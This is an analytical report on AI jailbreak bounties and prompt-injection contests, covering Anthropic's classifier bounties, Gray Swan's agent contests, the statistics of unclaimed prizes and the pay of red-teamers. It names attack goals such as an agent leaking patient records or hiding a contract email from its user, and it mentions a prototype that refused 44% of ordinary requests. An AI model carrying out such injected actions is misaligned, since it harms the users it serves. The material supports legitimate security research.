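Sophos also raises the possibility of planting fake flaws that only a careless automated system would report. Reporting one would count against the sender, whereas Gersbach and colleagues proposed paying people who find a planted flaw.

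### What this predicts for flaws in AI models

An AI agent can write thousands of prompts, try each one on a chatbot and save the conversations in which the chatbot gives a forbidden answer. The developer can then rerun the prompts automatically. In software, a successful rerun can remove much of the doubt about a report, because it shows that an attacker can crash the program or read someone's files. Rerunning a jailbreak shows only that the model will give the answer. Someone still has to decide whether the answer is correct and would help an attacker, and very few people can judge that for biological weapons.

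If an agent submits 1,000 conversations and an automated grader rejects 90% of them, a biologist who spends an hour on each of the rest will need 100 hours. The developer could rely more on the grader, but the scans of curl suggest that AI can misjudge how serious a finding is. A public bounty for any dangerous answer would probably attract far more submissions than experts could review.

The strain that AI-written reports put on software bounties strengthens the case for the narrow jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose fixed questions and approved participants limit how many answers experts have to judge. As in software, the drawback is that talented strangers may never get in.

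GitHub saves reviewers' time by generally not treating prompt injection as a flaw when the user chose to give the AI tool the harmful material. This is reasonable when a user pastes in a suspicious file, but less so when their agent reads hundreds of web pages for them. Prompt injection is also easier to judge than a jailbreak, because a reviewer can often check whether the agent leaked data or took a forbidden action. Valid prompt injection reports rose by 540% in HackerOne's 2025 figures, so at least some companies can process them.

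Developers may also receive valid reports faster than they can act on them. Rice advises software companies to fix whole classes of bugs instead of patching each one. AI developers would have to do the same, because 200 working jailbreaks could be variations on a few weaknesses. But fixes to models are often partial, so the agents could soon find 200 more.

The experience of software bounties applies least to AI models when the developer controls access to the model. If someone claims that a hosted chatbot gave a dangerous answer, the developer can look for the conversation in its logs, provided it keeps them. Sophos had no such easy way to check the fabricated report it received. A developer can also limit how many prompts an account sends. Neither safeguard works for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

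AI developers also have far more money than curl, and they can run automated attacks on their own models before offering to pay outsiders, so it would make sense for bounties to reward finding the flaws those attacks miss. But more money won't necessarily prevent a flood of reports. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, had to stop taking most reports about its open-source software after spending much of 2026 praising AI for finding bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

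## Results of bounties and contests against AI models

Anthropic has published results from seven rounds of paid testing of its safety classifiers, which are meant to block help with weapons or cyberattacks. Participants found a universal jailbreak in three of those rounds. In a fourth round, they found none, but experts outside the bounty broke the same system. In large prompt injection contests, participants have hijacked every model they attacked.

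### Anthropic's first test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which grew out of the bounty Anthropic announced in August 2024. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The payment for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

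To judge the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same questions. A language model turned those answers into checklists of key information, and a second automated step scored each participant's answers against the checklists. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the program, participants could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed.

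None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none passed on more than five. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes, or about $20 per estimated hour.

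The prototype was hard to break partly because it blocked so much. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for Anthropic to sell access to it, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They built a later version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of human effort in the paper's headline result were spent attacking the prototype.

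Participants also put much of their effort into fooling the grader. In the highest-scoring reports, many answers passed despite containing little that would help a weapon maker, so the scores understate how well the classifiers held up. Some of the 4,720 hours therefore tested the grader instead of the classifiers, as the multitask theory would predict when people are paid by score.

The results look less reassuring if an attacker can combine several jailbreaks. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained passing answers to the hardest question, and more than 30 contained passing answers to the easiest. The participants as a group therefore got passing answers to all ten questions, although no single report did. Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports and found that the best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions. The researchers did not pool reports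 across participants, as a group of attackers could.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic left this report out of the results because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but the flaw would have been just as useful to an attacker.

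### The public demo of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Exactly 339 people also passed the first question, so the count of participants may leave out those who tried it and failed.

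Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, but four teams did in the last two days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and two used different jailbreaks for different questions. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first team to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It decided to reward the other two teams too, and paid $55,000 in total.

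Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the demo opened, and the successes came a few days later. The money may have attracted stronger participants or kept existing ones working, or participants may simply have needed more time.

The demo again used an automated grader, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. This rate is low, but only four teams finished, so one wrong decision on the last question could have noticeably changed the result. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short of finishing.

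### Later rounds

In May 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to test its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and moved them to Claude Opus 4 when that round ended. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports results for four successive systems, two of which match those models and dates. Top rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to get answers to eight questions, and a jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it worked on more than five of them.

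The weakest of the four systems used two separate classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in it, four of which were universal, meaning they worked on all eight questions. They found only two high-risk jailbreaks, one of them universal, in a redesigned classifier that read each answer together with the request. Two later systems needed less compute, and participants found no universal jailbreak in either.

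The seventh round tested the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* gives the figures from Anthropic's documentation. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak but found two jailbreaks for particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and "more dual-use". A separate private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks.

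| System tested | Search effort | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | About 4,700 hours | None |
| Public demo on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Separate classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 queries | Four |
| Combined classifier on Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage system on Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | None |
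| Cheaper two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,700 hours | None |
| Cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | None |

The fifth row is the most informative. Participants in that bounty sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues write in a footnote that expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

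The number of high-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 queries fell from 0.0187 for the first and weakest of the four systems to 0.0051 for the latest. The latest figure rests on a single jailbreak in 198,000 queries. A system as weak as the first would have had one jailbreak or none in that many queries about 12% of the time. The trend is probably real, since all three later systems did better than the first, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

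Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two of the four systems. It replaced half the questions, showed participants the old ones with their checklists, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks, and cut the reward for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions. Better guidance should have made participants more effective, while lower pay for narrower jailbreaks gave them less reason to report those. The published figures don't show how much of the fall in the discovery rate came from better classifiers.

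### Gray Swan's prompt-injection contests

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a much larger event in March and April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, either by talking to the agent directly or by hiding instructions in material it read. They succeeded if the agent broke its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

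An AI system judged each submission first, and human experts from the institute reviewed the case if a participant appealed. The judges therefore did not work for the companies whose models were being attacked, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. Prizes went to participants who had the most successes, were the fastest, or broke a model first.

In late 2025, Gray Swan held a harder follow-up contest focused on prompt injection. Attackers usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from noticing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, they had to get an email-sorting agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

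In most settings, an ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack needed a score above 7 on each. The researchers based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
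| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Settings | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Participants succeeded against every model in both contests. In the second, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 settings that counted toward the results, and Opus in 13 of them.

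Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But participants could see the agent's conversation with its user up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, advantages that most attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

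The contest has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In November 2026, the report described a three-week public bounty with large prizes, in which participants attack agents as companies deploy them. Reflection and other developers are jointly funding it.

These contests always have winners because most of the prizes depend on how participants rank against each other. Gray Swan lists several past contests with all their prize money awarded, including this $171,800, but that would be true whether the models were strong or weak. Anthropic's and OpenAI's top rewards instead require participants to reach a fixed standard, so they can go unclaimed, and a developer can then present that as evidence of safety.

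### What an unclaimed prize proves

Suppose people search for 1,000 hours and nobody finds a universal jailbreak. The simplest way to interpret this is to assume that every hour has the same small chance of success, no matter who is searching or what they have already tried. If the true rate is *r* successes per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding nothing is e^(−*r*), which is about 5% when *r* = 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about three successes per 1,000 hours.

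That is a loose upper limit. At three per 1,000 hours, ten people working 40 hours each would have a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a week. The true rate could also be far lower, or even zero, because an empty result only sets an upper limit.

The longer a search goes without finding a universal jailbreak, the lower the upper limit on the plausible rate of finding one. Anthropic's first test found none in 4,720 hours, which gives a limit of about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. The public demo produced one in about 3,700 hours, a rate of 0.27 per 1,000, well below that limit. A system with the demo's rate would have had about a 28% chance of getting through the first test unbroken. The two systems could therefore have been equally strong, even though only one was broken.

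All these figures depend on the assumption that hours are interchangeable, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

#### Skill and persistence

Suppose 100 people each search for ten hours. Only one of them, an expert who would need 20 hours on average, has any chance of success. The expert has a 61% chance of failing in ten hours, so the test will probably find nothing. The formula would then count 1,000 hours of searching, although only the expert's ten could have found anything. An equally skilled attacker who spends 100 hours on the same system will almost certainly succeed.

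Success in these contests was at least somewhat concentrated among a few participants. Anthropic's public demo had 339 participants, and only four teams finished it. In Gray Swan's second contest, a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person, that worked in 21 settings and on nine models.

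The testing of Fable 5 fits the same pattern. According to SC Media, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within a few hours that worked for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, its testers had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step actions, but not to complete, long attacks. The institute cautioned that its results were provisional and that the time taken does not measure the safeguards' relative strength. The jailbreak was not universal. Still, a few experts made more progress in about two days than the published results show for the bounty's 1,000 hours.

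The number of hours each participant spends matters, as well as the total. In the bounty on Claude Opus 4, the one universal jailbreak of the redesigned classifier took its finder 100 hours. Active participants in Anthropic's first test spent an average of 26 hours each, and those in the public demo spent about 11. If a system takes 100 hours to understand, ten people spending 100 hours each will test it much harder than 100 people spending ten hours each.

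#### The size of the prize

An unclaimed $15,000 prize may mean that finding a universal jailbreak would take more than $15,000 worth of effort, or that the best searchers had better-paid work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with a bigger incentive, because Anthropic paid them once their attacks produced answers with half the detail of the unguarded model's.

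An unclaimed prize is evidence only about the flaws that people chose to report to that program, since someone who finds a jailbreak can take it elsewhere. 0DIN, a separate bounty program for AI flaws, claimed in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it already knew of 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5. The claim is good advertising for 0DIN, and it does not show that any of the 11 were universal.

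#### Real attackers

Some attackers can work for far longer than any contest lasts. They can share discoveries, run automated searches for months, and try again whenever a developer changes its model. They also don't need to meet a contest's definition of success, since someone planning one attack may need help with only two or three steps.

In other ways, contests are easier than real attacks. Anthropic pointed out that participants in its demo could learn from the grader within moments whether an answer was good enough. A would-be weapon maker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and update them when it discovers a weakness. A contest may therefore overstate the danger from amateurs while understating the danger from a patient, well-funded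 group.

#### A different system

Developers rarely test exactly what they later sell. Only people in the test used the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Before the release of Fable 5, one outside company, Trajectory Labs, worked for five days to get past an earlier version of its safeguards and have the model behind them, Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. In Gray Swan's second contest, most of the models had their extended reasoning switched off. The new bounty should reduce this mismatch for prompt injection because it targets deployed agents.

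Safeguards also change after a test. Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026 to block more. For Fable 5.1, released later that year, the company relaxed the safeguards to let users search for software vulnerabilities. It expects the relaxed safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. The 1,000 hours of testing in the original bounty did not cover either version of the safeguards.

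### What contests measure well and badly

Anthropic's bounties give some idea of how much work a jailbreak takes, which a simple pass or fail does not. The published averages include only people who succeeded, so they leave out the time spent by those who failed. For the latest classifier system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to discover, while participants as a group spent about 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to an attacker as skilled as the person who found the jailbreak, and the group total is more useful to a company planning a bounty. Participants reported their own discovery times.

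When many people attack several models under the same rules, the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of how often attacks succeed in absolute terms. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default model, so participants probably didn't choose targets by reputation. Most models in the second contest faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better than most others, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

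Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks best in both the live contest and a replay test, but the ranking of the other models differed. In the live contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest success rate. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, 45% worked on Gemini, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova Premier and 2.5% on Claude.

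Rates from different contests are harder to compare, because organizers choose what to count. In the spring 2025 contest, participants succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by sessions, each of which can include many attempts. Prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%.

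*Remaining flaws.* Reports to software bounties usually slow down as hunters find the easier bugs. In Gray Swan's second contest, however, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end. This could mean that the models had a practically endless supply of weaknesses, but it may also partly reflect people reusing a few discoveries. The organizers removed only exact copies of earlier attacks, so an attack that worked again with a few words changed counted as another success.

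Training data may be the most useful product of these programs. Anthropic changed its original design to address two general weaknesses that its early rounds exposed. Gray Swan gave each developer the successful attacks on that developer's models, and gave the full collection to the British and American government institutes. It also built a private benchmark from 4,700 of the spring contest's attacks. These made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of settings with one attempt per setting, and in nearly all settings within 100 attempts.

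Attacks that beat well-defended models are especially valuable because they often work on other models too. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer that wants to find weaknesses shared across models should therefore pay people to attack the best-defended ones, even though each dollar will buy far fewer successful attacks.

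The American institute, CAISI, calls such contests "a unique way to assess" how secure AI systems are against attackers. The contests do this well for goals that organizers specify in advance, but they provide little evidence about other goals, including the slow harms, hidden biases and deceptive behavior that published bounty rules also leave out. A system that refused every request would have won the contests in this section, because none of them penalized safeguards for blocking harmless requests.

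### Bounty results as public assurance

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said a bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. It also said outside red-teaming organizations had not found one. Quartz (2026) repeated a broader version of the claim, which covered thousands of hours of testing by two governments and other organizations.

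The claim is consistent with everything published about those tests, but it leaves a lot out. Participants found two narrower jailbreaks, and the British institute found another. Anthropic's own automated attacker succeeded on 5.4% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison is better evidence for the safeguards than the unclaimed prize, because it shows how much they changed the result. Anthropic reported these results in its technical documentation, which far fewer people read than the announcement.

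Within days of the release, outsiders reported jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek and others, but Anthropic disputed how serious they were. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic said again that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. It also said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and that it expected people to find many minor ones and some narrow, harmful ones. This second statement is a much better description of what the testing supports. At the same time, the company opened a HackerOne program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks.

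Anthropic has since changed the standard in its public statements. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company says it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", the highest of five levels on a scale it drafted with other companies. The scale takes account of how many tasks a jailbreak works on, but also how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to obtain.

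The new standard is closer to what the public cares about, because a jailbreak that works on every question is not very dangerous if the answers are already in textbooks. But a model can meet the standard and still have jailbreaks of high severity, the next level down. The standard also depends more on judgment than a count of answered questions does, so outsiders will find it harder to check. The Fable 5.1 announcement cites the company's own tests, work by two outside organizations and automated attacks by Gray Swan. It does not mention a bounty or how many hours anyone spent.

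## Surveys of bounty hunters and the pay of AI red-teamers

How thoroughly outsiders test a model depends on who they are and how long they can afford to search. Researchers have asked bounty hunters about both, but the most detailed surveys and interviews took place between 2019 and 2021 and concern software. There is much less research on people who attack AI models, and it is newer.

### What hunters say they want

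For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 56 hunters, asking them to list everything that affected their decisions. They reduced the answers to 54 items and, in a second survey, asked 159 hunters to rate how much each one mattered. They also interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes each.

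The step from "very important" to "extremely important" may differ in size from the step below it, so averaging the ratings would be misleading. The researchers instead looked only at which of two items each person rated higher, and used these comparisons to give every item a score. If two items score *a* and *b*, the model's estimated chance that a hunter prefers the first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Among the benefits of bounty hunting, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would prefer money to learning only about 53% of the time, and money to reputation about 80% of the time.

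| Question | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of bounty hunting | Money | Learning | Enjoyment | Merchandise and other non-cash rewards |
| Choosing a program | Scope | Expected reward | Price list for each kind of bug | Company's country |
| Challenges | Slow or missing replies | Disappointing decisions | Unclear scope | Language or communication difficulties |
| Useful platform features | Easy payment | Easy reporting | Reading other people's reports | Triage by the platform |

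Hunters put scope ahead of reward because they use it to guess how many bugs they will find. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope. If AI testers think the same way, a jailbreak bounty with five fixed questions may need a large prize to compete with a broad software program.

Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope. Researchers can learn about this reluctance only by asking, because payment records don't include unreported flaws.

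Eighteen interviewees learned by reading other hunters' public reports, so publishing reports helps train new hunters. In *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, Telang and Hydari (2025) argue for mandatory disclosure standards because secrecy can delay fixes and leave customers unaware of risks. The case for publishing is weaker for jailbreaks that still work, since attackers can learn from them too.

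### Stated motives and payment records

Bounty hunters rank money as their top motive, but in the payment records, doubling the average reward brings in only about 20% more bugs. These findings can both be true, because someone with a full-time job may refuse to hunt for free but have no spare time to hunt more when rewards rise.

The two kinds of evidence also cover different people. Akgul and colleagues invited 586 hunters who had a public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020, and most of the 159 ratings probably came from this group. At Google, Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of new researchers never find a bug. The survey therefore leans toward successful hunters, who are probably the most likely to care about prices.

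Reputation came second to last among the benefits, although earlier studies of HackerOne had suggested it was a major reason why people report bugs to programs that pay nothing. The records don't include people's reasons for reporting. Eight interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that something mattered more to them than money. One looked for unpaid programs because their bugs were easier to find.

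Hunters may also play down how much they want status. But reputation can be useful even to hunters who don't value it for its own sake, because it brings invitations to private programs. Nine interviewees said that companies don't take hunters seriously without it. Hunters could therefore rate reputation low as a benefit and still work hard to get it.

Hunters complain most about slow replies, but they do not see the work that the managers interviewed by Plantin and Hurel have to do before they can answer. Interviews with both sides can explain a delay, but showing how long hunters typically wait would require companies' own records.

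### Income and unpaid work

In the larger survey, 115 people reported their yearly income from bounties. About 29% earned less than $1,000, half earned between $1,000 and $30,000, 11% earned between $30,000 and $75,000, and 10% earned more. Over half of the respondents spent less than ten hours a week on bounties, so a low yearly income did not always mean low hourly pay. Someone who works ten hours a week for 50 weeks makes $2 an hour if they earn $1,000 a year and $60 an hour if they earn $30,000.

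These figures may be too optimistic. Akgul and colleagues warn that respondents might have exaggerated their success, and people who tried bounties and gave up are mostly missing from the survey.

Payment data from the 2010s look worse. In Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), most participants in several programs had sold only one or two bugs. The top 1% in the Facebook data, seven people, accounted for 274 bugs. They averaged $34,255 a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, and the top 1% in the HackerOne data averaged $16,544. These people may have earned more from other programs. Trail of Bits, itself a consulting firm, concluded that companies should consider hiring consultants.

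The market has grown since then. HackerOne's programs paid $81 million in the 12 months to June 2025, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*, and the 100 largest programs paid $51 million of that. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported over 1,950 programs, so the rest paid an average of about $16,000 each.

Red Hot Cyber also reported that the top 100 hunters together earned $31.8 million. That is 39% of the money if it covers the same 12 months, but their share was much smaller if it covers their whole careers. On the bounty platform of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, 43 hunters earned more than $13,000 in 2025 and six earned more than $65,000.

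Where hunters live affects what these sums are worth. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, a typical payment in 2022 was around $250, and many of Bugcrowd's hunters were men aged 18 to 25 in places such as India, the Philippines and South America. The security researcher Matt Tait had never heard of anyone in cybersecurity quitting a job to hunt bounties full time for the money. Such people are rare, but one of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees hunted full time.

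Unpaid hours are hard to count because platforms' payment records don't include searches that lead to no report. Unpaid reports give a partial idea. About three quarters of reports to HackerOne are invalid, and duplicates usually earn nothing either. Pay can be even more uneven in AI contests. Hundreds of people took part in Anthropic's public demo, but only four teams won money. Gray Swan's two large contests in 2025 each offered about $86 in prizes per participant. The best attackers won far more than that, and many others won nothing.

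Ellis and Stevens call this piecework. Their report draws on more than 40 interviews with hunters and security experts, according to an event announcement by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies. They argue that companies welcome diverse outsiders but deny them the job security and access that regular security staff have. They also worry that a supply of workers without job security makes it easier for companies to release unfinished products and patch them later. An economic model by Gal-Or and colleagues also predicts earlier releases.

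The hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed were less uniformly negative. Fourteen praised the flexible hours, and one was glad to escape the deadlines of a development job. But nine described stress about when or whether they would be paid. Four kept a full-time job for stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting full time. One of those five thought an income of more than $150,000 was possible but didn't want to live on irregular payments.

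### Who gets left out

Of the 159 people in the larger survey, 147 were men, as were all 24 interviewees. For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people who look for software flaws and belong to marginalized groups the field tends to exclude, including women, LGBTQ+ people and people of color in North America and Europe. Only seven said they took part in bounties, so the interviews are better evidence about the profession than about bounty programs.

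Five of the 16 had to learn the work in their own time, and five struggled with the cost of training. Most of those who found a mentor did so through a job, which is little help to someone looking for their first job. All 16 had experienced bias. Eight described sexism against themselves or someone close to them, and three described sexual assault.

Bounty hunting should in some ways be easier to enter than a profession with these problems, because a hunter doesn't need a degree, a job interview or a real name. One woman had made $2,000 to $3,000 in a weekend. Three participants chose usernames that hid their identities. Bugcrowd's new identity checks might make people like them uneasy, even if the platform keeps the information private.

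But a bounty pays only people who already have the skills, and it pays them late or not at all. Five participants said that not knowing whether a company would acknowledge a bug put them off. One said a company offered money for a report, then withdrew the offer after deciding the report was merely "informational". A person with savings can absorb that loss more easily than someone who has just paid for a training course.

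The study probably understates these barriers because nearly everyone in it had managed to enter the field. Fulton and colleagues call for better teaching materials and for mentors who recommend newcomers for work. AI developers could use this advice too, because a program that accepts only people with a record of finding flaws excludes those whom such barriers kept from building one.

### The work of AI red-teamers

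AI red-teaming attracted people from outside security because early attacks on chatbots often required more skill with words than with code. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents require more technical knowledge, since a tester may have to set up a web page or another source that the agent will read.

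Red-teamers also see different kinds of material. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) distinguishes testers who look for security holes from those who try to get racist, sexist or otherwise hateful output. Repeated exposure to such output has harmed content moderators and crowd workers, and according to the paper, the hazards for red-teamers will probably depend heavily on how organizations employ them.

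Red-teamers face an additional strain because they help produce the abusive material, while moderators review what other people wrote. A red-teamer may have to think like an abuser and keep a conversation going until the model joins in. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the necessary skill an "antagonistic imagination".

The evidence on how often this causes lasting harm is poor. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 red-teamers from companies and universities about how they reacted to harmful content and what their managers did to support them. The first two interviews were used to develop the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Such interviews can identify sources of distress that a company has overlooked. But 17 people are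 too few to show how common the distress is, and anyone who quit because of it may be harder to recruit.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) borrows possible remedies from other professions. Employers could present the work as part of a mission to protect people. Red-teamers could practice "de-roling", a routine for stepping out of a character after a session, as an actor might. The paper also recommends more secure employment. This would cost the most, but testers who depend on the next contract may hesitate to admit that the work is upsetting, and a relaxation exercise can't solve that problem.

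Paying per finding could make this worse. A salaried tester can stop for the afternoon without losing pay, while a contestant who stops may lose the prize to a rival. Volunteers and crowdsourced testers also get only the support the organizer chooses to provide. However, most AI bounties exclude hateful or abusive output, so much of the most upsetting work probably falls to employees and contractors.

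### Paid networks and Gray Swan's Arena

A developer can avoid some of these problems by hiring testers directly. In September 2023, OpenAI invited experts from many fields to join its Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay members for the projects they joined but did not guarantee everyone work, and said some might contribute as little as five to ten hours in a year.

Security platforms also sell contracted testing. HackerOne, whose clients include Anthropic, offers penetration tests as well as bounties. A penetration test is an agreed attempt to break into a system, usually over a set period and followed by a report.

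Gray Swan connects public contests to this kind of private work. It relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on October 20, 2026, with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection attacks. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

The new Arena also has beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions and certificates that people can show to employers. Gray Swan can invite the top performers to join its red-teaming community and work on real testing projects. It also runs private arenas for AI developers, where approved participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without the safeguards that are always present in the public competitions.

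For a newcomer, then, a contest is partly an audition. That gives people a reason to enter even if they are unlikely to win a prize, and it lets someone like the Melbourne lawyer get noticed without a security background. Most contestants will not get a job this way, but the developers still benefit from their attacks.

Gray Swan requires a human participant to drive each AI agent being tested. Participants who ignore an agent doing something it shouldn't can expect to be banned from the current contest and all later ones. The company also checks its simulated environments for ways an agent could escape and watches for agents that might have done so. The human-driver rule fits with these precautions, but it may also limit unattended mass attacks, in which case the contest would understate what a determined attacker could automate.

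Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. Safeguards have improved, and agents are harder to set up and attack than chatbots. In 2024, skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The Arena's community on the chat service Discord has stayed at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep people interested.

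Fredrikson has a commercial reason to describe skilled testers as scarce, since Gray Swan sells access to them. The harder contest in late 2025 drew only about a quarter as many people as the one that spring, which is compatible with the claim, but it also offered only about a quarter of the prize money. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, so training may be able to reduce the shortage.

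### Who pays when a search finds nothing

In the earlier example of a lone searcher, a 10% chance at a $25,000 prize was worth $25 an hour for 100 hours of work. The developer could instead pay that wage directly, or pay $15 an hour plus a $10,000 prize, for the same average cost of $2,500. If the search fails, the searcher gets nothing under the prize-only scheme, $2,500 under the wage and $1,500 under the mixture.

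Someone who accepts the prize-only offer ten times, working 1,000 hours in all, still has a 35% chance of earning nothing. A large company can bear that kind of risk much more easily than a freelancer can. But a company that pays by the hour may get 100 hours of halfhearted work.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of an empty search | Failed attacks | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | The developer | The tester can record them without losing income | The developer pays for careful work, but also for slow work |
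| Fixed fee | The developer, though the tester loses if the job takes longer than expected | The contract can require a record | The tester gains by finishing quickly, so the contract must say what the report should contain |
| Prize or bounty | The tester | The tester has little reason to record them | Detail beyond what the judges require earns nothing, unless there is a bonus for quality |
| Hourly pay plus a bonus for findings | Both | The tester can record them, but has a reason to move on to something more promising | A large bonus for findings can draw time away from explanation |

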